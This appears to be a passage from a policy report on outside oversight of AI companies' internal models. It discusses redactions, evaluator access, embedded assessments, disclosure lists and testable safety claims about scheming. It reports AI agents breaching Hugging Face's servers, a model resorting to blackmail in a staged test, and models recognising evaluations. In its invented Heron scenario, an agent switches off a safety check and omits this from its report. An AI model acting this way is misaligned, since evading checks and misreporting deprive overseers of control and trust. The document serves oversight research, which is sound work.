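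Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop research from speeding up further. Competitors could use that analysis to see where their own work might stall. But the redaction is a considerable loss to the public, who would need the same analysis to judge how soon AI might improve itself with little human help.

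Anthropic was less protective of its product plans than of the methods that made its research faster. According to The Indian Express, METR's report gives codenames for three unreleased models and the months they finished training. It also says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A company that mainly wanted to hide its next products would probably have removed those dates.

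### Legal exposure, staff time and the supply of evaluators

An evaluator's notes can end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They add that voluntary reviews could penalise the companies that accept them, since a company that refuses creates no such record.

OpenAI had reason to worry about legal and political scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing. OpenAI's one-week limit on the outside investigation excluded much of what the agents did inside the company. That activity was probably the most embarrassing part, but it may also have revealed the most about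 OpenAI's infrastructure, so security could also explain the limit.

Evaluators' own fear of embarrassing a company also affects their reports, in ways that a count of redactions would not show. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to The Indian Express. They stood by their findings, but said they had also weighed the risk of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. In its four-company pilot, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

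An example from August is harder to explain by the risk of theft or competition. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

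That uncertainty would have been useless to a hacker and would have taught rivals little. It mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a danger threshold. The omission fits a wish to avoid awkward questions better than a fear of theft, though the company may simply have been summarising. Three months later, with a stock market listing planned for the same month, Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled. The publication counts somewhat against the idea that the company suppresses bad news, but some investors may have considered the doubling good news.

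How companies treat governments is another test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note. A company that mainly feared legal trouble would have shown officials as little as possible. Because the two government institutes cannot fine anyone and don't sell AI models, giving them access is less risky than giving it to a regulator or a rival.

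Yet labs may accept some testing by rivals. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies came close to agreeing to test each other's models. A company that would let its main competitor query a model is probably not worried that ordinary queries will reveal its most important secrets.

Staff time and launch schedules explain some of the short testing periods. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that longer evaluations could delay releases and take up the time of staff who must supervise them. But schedules are a weaker explanation when staff are already using the model. Starting to evaluate Mythos Preview earlier, during its 42 days of staff use, would have given hurried evaluators more time without delaying the announcement. Time pressure also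 cannot explain why companies redact reports, since redacting a text takes more work than leaving it alone.

Evaluators are in short supply. The same few organisations appear in nearly every case, and Charnock and colleagues expect on-site reviews to draw these organisations' staff away from other work. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company, which narrows the field further. The shortage helps explain why METR has only six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally for lack of time. METR's recent funding should ease the shortage, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still deciding which evaluators could enter and on what terms.

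### Why access widened in 2026

The security risk did not shrink during 2026. Hackers targeted METR in the spring, and in July AI agents broke into another company's servers. Yet by mid-October, METR had the deepest known access of any outside evaluator to a frontier company. METR's account of the two incidents does not mention any company reducing METR's access afterwards.

Between March and October, the main change was that companies became more willing to let outside researchers work in their offices on company computers, as METR's new team does at Anthropic. Companies could reasonably reply that they had found a safer method, but banks had used similar arrangements for years and Anthropic had already hosted a METR researcher in March.

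Some of this willingness came before the summer's incidents, so pressure after July sped up a change that had already begun. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk with access to unredacted drafts and other non-public evidence. METR's four-company pilot followed in the spring. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, notes that each company also received a private report.

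The Hugging Face breach probably did most to speed up outside access. The Institute for Security and Technology presents OpenAI's decision to bring in METR and Redwood as a response to demands from advocacy groups, Congress and the state attorneys general. The breach was also one of Amodei's reasons for promising permanent access, and Altman matched that promise. These events made it harder for the companies to refuse evaluators, although no new law required them to accept any.

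The October negotiations also moved quickly. Reuters' sources said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October, as The Indian Express reported. A week later, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without its approval. Anthropic is unlikely to have solved a security problem in three days, so it could probably have accepted looser terms earlier. The timing rests on anonymous sources, and Anthropic disputes part of their account, but the final terms are public.

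Even so, public access has grown much less than evaluators' access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it could read five passages that the public could not. By November, METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", according to the Associated Press, but the redactions limited how precisely it could state its estimates of the acceleration. The risk of stolen keys or weights is mostly a reason to limit what evaluators can access. Limits on what they can publish need another reason, and the one Anthropic gave in November concerned other developers.

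### What would separate the explanations

Companies could label each redaction as a matter of security, trade secrets or law, so that readers could count how often security was cited as the reason. An evaluator who had read the original could say whether each label was right. METR did part of this in March, when it considered whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its sabotage report. In November, Anthropic gave one description for all its redactions rather than labeling each one.

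Delayed publication would also help to tell the reasons apart. A training method loses commercial value once rivals have found a better one, and a description of a monitor stops being useful to attackers once the company replaces the monitor. If companies published redacted passages after a year or two, readers could see what kind of information the companies had been protecting. If a company still refused to publish details of a method that competitors had long overtaken, that would suggest it was worried about something else, such as its reputation.

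Another test is to compare evaluators. If companies mainly feared theft, the evaluators with the best security would get the most access. If they mainly feared competitors, the most access would go to evaluators who worked for no other lab. METR had two security incidents this year and works with several of Anthropic's rivals, yet it has the deepest access at Anthropic. Its long record with the company seems to have outweighed both concerns. Anthropic's stricter terms for new evaluators also support this explanation. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic trusts an evaluator whose behaviour it can predict. Testing that reading would require an evaluator with METR's experience and a more hostile attitude.

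The simplest evidence would be the gap between when Anthropic's staff start using each new internal model and when METR's team can test it. The team already has Anthropic's devices, desks and permissions, so neither the risk of a stolen key nor the work of arranging access could explain a gap of weeks. Anthropic would need to give some other reason.

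## What proposals for outside oversight would require

Publishing the date METR first gets each new internal model would be almost no burden to Anthropic. Most proposals for outside oversight would require more. Researchers want companies to adopt stricter rules for their own staff, report regularly on the models they use, host evaluators permanently, or stop training until they can argue that continuing is safe. The proposals also differ in how much outsiders would learn, and the public would learn little from some that would burden a company heavily.

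### Rules and committees inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues propose that companies set rules for who may use an internal system and for which tasks. An Internal Deployment Team would supervise everyday use under an Internal Deployment Oversight Board. They also want companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, share selected information with governments and other chosen parties, and plan with governments for emergencies.

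If a research group wanted to let a model launch its own training runs, the group would need a rule that allows it. The team could check that the monitors cover the new activity, and the board could refuse. Anthropic did some of this in its day of checks on Mythos Preview, but research leaders reviewed the result.

A company could set this up fairly quickly, since it needs no outsiders. But the public would then learn only what the company chose to share, unless the board had outside members who were free to publish their disagreements.

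The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal safety processes, because internal teams know their own systems best. It considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that approach or reach thresholds of dangerous capability. By that reasoning, companies should open their most capable internal models to outsiders first.

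### A list of things to disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that companies give outsiders information about their internal models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table condenses their list and fills it in for Heron, an invented model used by 600 employees of an invented company.

| Category | What the company reports | Public summary for Heron | Confidential report on Heron |
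|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models; scores on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; share of internal computing that goes to internal models; areas where it is well ahead of public models | "A successor to our public model, much better at long coding tasks" | Exact scores; 62% of the computing power that runs models inside the company goes to Heron |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | "Staff use it for coding and experiments, often for hours at a time" | Which pipelines it works on; experts review 70% of its changes to them |
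| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; how the company stress-tested them; results of tests for misalignment and for how well its reasoning can be monitored | "We monitor its coding agents and have tried to fool the monitors" | Test results and known gaps |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff rules; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it updates its practices; who has access | "About 600 staff have access. It may not handle customer data unsupervised" | Teams with extra permissions; the plan for withdrawing access |

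The public gets high-level or redacted summaries, and regulators and trusted outsiders get the details through secure channels. A company could also publish some of those details later or in a less specific form. For example, it could tell auditors and regulators immediately how Heron relates to its other models, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish normalised figures on computing power, such as the change since last quarter, so that outsiders could see research automation growing without learning the company's budget.

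Charnock, Moreno and colleagues expect reporting to be a modest burden. They suggest that companies report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that companies already run such tests for releases. They concede that summaries cannot remove every worry about reputation, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

No item on the list would cover the Hugging Face attack. A company would report which behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, but not how often its monitors have caught something. The company also fills in the list itself. If it reported that experts reviewed 70% of Heron's changes when they had reviewed only 40%, a regulator without a right to inspect the company would see only the 70% figure.

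### GovAI's design for embedded assessments

Evaluators inside the company could check that figure against the records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues published GovAI's design for such assessments on 21 September 2026, nine days after Altman's pledge. They set out seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle in advance.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Internal agent monitoring; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
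| How to gather information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of staff who do similar risk work or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long | Fixed; flexible; continuous | Continuous |
| When | At the company's discretion; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand; evaluators control their reports |
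| What to publish | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights |
| Where to take concerns | No procedure; a senior employee; the board or another oversight body; government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Evaluators would test every stage of monitoring, from detection to human review, because losses at each stage compound. If monitors see 99% of activity and flag 80% of the harmful actions in it, and staff read 90% of those alerts in time, the company catches about 71% of harmful actions before they do damage. Publishing only the 99% figure would make the company look much safer than it is.

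Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was unmonitored, yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also cite METR's finding that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, against 52% when they could not. Evaluators would therefore want to know which monitors can read the agent's reasoning. The last stage, human review of what the monitors flag, has had the least attention, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated this stage.

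For security controls, evaluators would examine what agents can reach, which credentials they hold, and whether the company applies its own containment rules consistently. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. However, according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring found a possible way for Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions, so monitoring and security controls are hard to review separately in practice.

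To assess alignment, evaluators would compare checkpoints from one training run, which could reveal changes that a test of the final checkpoint alone could not show. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, for example, signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would also ask alignment researchers whether they expect their techniques to keep working over the next three, six and twelve months.

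OpenAI selects what Apollo Research sees and which employees it talks to. The GovAI design recommends that evaluators instead get any relevant information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. This would have drawbacks for companies, because documents they share may become evidence in court, and staff who know that evaluators can read their messages may move awkward conversations elsewhere.

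Continuous access is the most expensive recommendation, but the argument for it is strong. A company that knows the date of a visit can make its practices look better beforehand. Unannounced visits would prevent that, but vetting and supervising strangers at short notice is hard. Evaluators who are permanently on site see ordinary working conditions. They may also grow close to the company's staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers based elsewhere periodically review the findings.

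Much depends on how narrow a company's right to redact is. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits on redaction to Amodei's proposal, under which a company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report, so a company could follow this rule and still publish very little. A tighter rule might cover only details a rival could copy directly, such as a training recipe.

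The company would also have to publish a response stating which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. Neither Anthropic's agreement with METR nor OpenAI's with its assessors is publicly known to include this requirement. Publishing a response would take little effort and would show readers which findings led to changes.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

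In every arrangement so far, the company has chosen its evaluator. Anthropic also pays one evaluator, Accenture, though Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. NPR found that the press releases about the Accenture partnership did not mention the possible conflict.

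Evaluators that refuse payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It shares a research centre with some staff from AI companies, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, but a rule like that does not cover friendships.

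Barring everyone with ties to the industry would leave few people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues accept this and recommend disclosure of conflicts, no payment that depends on the findings, and no significant commercial ties. They also suggest waiting periods before evaluators join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors.

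A company that can choose its evaluators has influence even over those that take no money. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and narrowed its assessment to fit. It got four days, a fifth of the 20 business days that the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. OpenAI could limit what the assessment would find without editing SecureBio's text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

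Paying evaluators from pooled money, which Anthropic has said it would prefer, would end direct payments from the company being evaluated. But the company would keep much of its influence over evaluators if it could still reject those it found troublesome. Someone else, such as a regulator or an industry fund with independent trustees, would have to choose the evaluator or at least offer the company a short list.

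### Finding enough evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR and Apollo Research have each committed six people to one company. If all six companies that signed the White House accord hosted teams of that size, the evaluators would need 36 people. Each team would still have to split up to cover monitoring, security and alignment, and Charnock and colleagues think that some of the alignment work requires expertise comparable to a senior company researcher's. Rotating staff to protect their independence would require even more people.

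Hiring is only one way to close the gap. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the GovAI paper with Charnock, points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Standard contracts would spare evaluators from negotiating each agreement from scratch. Companies could also run tests that evaluators supply, at least at first, though evaluators would have to trust the company to run them properly.

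In the meantime, someone has to decide where the few available evaluators work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evaluators who already worked inside a company would lose less time to surprise launches. But if all of them moved into the two companies that have invited them, nobody would be left to test other companies' models.

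### Claims that evaluators can test

Even an embedded team with full access has to decide what it is trying to establish. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that developers state safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

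OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo uses four such claims about subversion, covering training, testing, internal use and detectability. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day after Apollo's principles, had set out a stricter version, in which a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. A company that accepted this would have to stop, or at least explain itself, when a claim failed. OpenAI has agreed to have the claims assessed, which is a much smaller commitment.

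To check the claim about training, evaluators would need what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. They would examine checkpoints, training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Checkpoints would not show, for example, that a company saw a problem in March and kept training until June.

METR's proposal of 14 October, which includes employee-like access to code and private interviews with staff, fits well with these claims. The claims are definite enough for evaluators to try to disprove, and private interviews are a good way to hear of a counterexample that nobody wrote down. According to Tom's Guide, METR's approach to investigating incidents also includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

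OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. Most other proposals apply only once staff start using a model, but theft of the weights or misbehaviour is already possible during training. The company would have to set the points at which training stops, write the safety case, and give someone the authority to reject it. Unless outsiders such as Transluce read the safety case, however, the public would know only that the company was satisfied with its own argument.

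Safety cases rest on assumptions about the tests behind them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that regulation should make developers state and justify these assumptions. They include that the developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that success or failure on a test task indicates something about the real danger it stands for, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought that many such assumptions could not yet be well justified. If that is still true, a developer who wrote an honest safety case would often have to stop training, and a regulator who wanted training to continue would have to accept a weaker argument.

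The UK AI Security Institute made a related criticism of tests for scheming in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, its report found that many such tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers set up a fictional situation in which a model resorted to blackmail, and kept adjusting it to close off the model's other options. Researchers who defend such work reply that it shows what a model can do, even if it doesn't show what the model will do in ordinary use.

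A control condition would answer part of the criticism. If a model switches off a safety check in 30 of 200 test runs in which the check blocks its task, evaluators could repeat the runs with a check that blocks nothing. If the model switches that off in 28 of 200 runs, it is probably careless with settings in general. If it does so in only 2, it probably switched off the original check because the check blocked its task, which would cast doubt on Apollo's claim about testing.

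Another problem with staged tests is that models may recognise them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Records of ordinary internal work help, but there is so much material that evaluators need other AI systems to read it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these systems also need evaluating, and that results at one level, such as a model in a laboratory, may not carry over to another, such as many agents working in a company.

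Evaluation still has value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize from results beyond the specific settings of a test, but he also thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. Evaluators can support a conclusion like that, about a particular kind of behaviour in present models. They have much less basis for confirming that a company's next model will be safe.

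### Ten weeks with Heron

Suppose the invented company's staff use Heron for ten weeks before its release. Quarterly reports are due at the end of week 7. The embedded team has the access that GovAI recommends, and a second team checks Apollo's four claims. The company must also make a safety case before it trains Heron further.

| Week | Inside the company | Release-time testing | Disclosure list | GovAI's embedded assessment | Claims and safety case |
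|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 researchers start using Heron | Nothing | Regulators get benchmark scores and learn how Heron relates to public models | Evaluators test Heron and read the company's own results | Evaluators read the four claims and the evidence for them |
| 2 | Access widens to 600 staff | Nothing | Nothing new | Evaluators check that monitors cover the new users' agents | Evaluators look for training tasks that rewarded subversion |
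| 3 | Heron gets permission to launch training experiments | Nothing | Nothing new | Evaluators review the new permission | Evaluators ask whether the claim about internal use covers this work |
| 4 | An agent switches off a safety check that is delaying its job and leaves this out of its report; a monitor flags it, but nobody reads the alert | Nothing | Nothing new | Evaluators may find the alert if they sample the review queue | Evaluators may find the case in the records of flagged behaviour |
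| 5 | Staff read the alert and find two more cases | Nothing | Nothing, unless the law requires an incident report | Evaluators question staff and report to the senior employee responsible for safety | The claim that Heron never attempted subversion fails |
| 6 | The company wants to train Heron further to correct the behaviour | Nothing | Regulators get new scores if the retraining is a major update | Evaluators compare checkpoints from before and after | Training waits for a safety case that accounts for the three cases |
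| 7 | Quarterly reports fall due | Nothing | Regulators get the full report; the public gets a summary | The public gets a detailed report, with redactions | The public learns that a claim failed, if evaluators may publish before release |
| 8 | The company sets a launch date | Evaluators hear about Heron | Nothing new | Evaluators check whether staff now read alerts in time | Evaluators test whether the new claims hold |
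| 9 | Final preparations | Evaluators get five business days with a near-final checkpoint | Nothing new | Work continues | Work continues |
| 10 | Release | The public gets a system card | The public can compare the summary with the system card | Work continues; the next report is due in week 20 | Work continues |

The release-time evaluators don't know Heron exists for seven weeks. By the time they get it, the company has already retrained it, and they may find nothing wrong. The public will hear about what happened in week 4 only if the company includes it in the system card, as Anthropic did with the early versions of Mythos Preview.

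Under the disclosure list, regulators know about Heron from the first week and can see that it is good at research, but they do not know that it switched off a safety check. They would learn of the three cases only through an incident report, and only if the company judged them serious enough. The internal board that Stix and colleagues propose has no column because outsiders would learn nothing from it unless they sat on it. It might still have done the most good, by refusing in week 3 to let Heron launch experiments until somebody was reading the alerts.

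The embedded team has the best chance of finding the unread alert before the company does, but only if it samples the queue that week. Its larger advantage is that it can afterwards question the staff who missed the alert and watch whether the repair lasts. Apollo's claims make the finding easier for an outsider to interpret. "Heron switched off a check three times" might sound minor, but it is hard for a company to play down the failure of a claim it made in writing. The company could still argue that Heron was careless and did not mean to subvert anything, and evaluators would need something like the control test to settle that.

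Whether the public would learn about Heron's internal use before its release depends heavily on when quarterly deadlines fall. If they fell at random, one would land in the ten weeks before release about 77% of the time (70 days out of 91). Evaluators could avoid this dependence on timing by publishing a short notice whenever staff outside the original team get a new model. The company would object that such a notice reveals an unannounced product. Anthropic addressed this problem in November by allowing METR to use codenames. OpenAI's terms for Transluce would not allow even a codenamed notice, since Transluce may not publish results about a model that is still internal-only.

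If the company cancelled the launch in week 8, release-time testing would never begin. The embedded team would continue its work, and the duty to report to regulators would remain.

### When the company ignores a finding

The company might instead decide in week 5 that the three cases do not matter. Under the GovAI design, the evaluators would raise their concern with the named senior employee, who would be formally accountable for the response. If that person did nothing, the evaluators could go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report in week 7 would list the recommendation as outstanding, and the company would have to publish its reasons for rejecting it.

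Charnock and colleagues note weaknesses in each step. A senior employee may have reasons to play a finding down, or too little authority to act on it. A board helps only if it is independent and can compel the company to act. They want especially serious concerns to go to a government body as a last resort, but they think this will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, since a company can decline to host evaluators who might report it. They also want protection for individual evaluators who report serious risks directly to the authorities. California's law probably does not protect them, because it leaves out contractors.

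Under the embedded assessment, 600 people could still be using Heron in week 8 even if evaluators published their disagreement in week 7. A safety case could block further training only if the person judging it was willing to reject it, and that person would probably work for the company. NPR reports that Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. For Heron, the law would also have to name someone who could suspend its use until the company had dealt with the finding.
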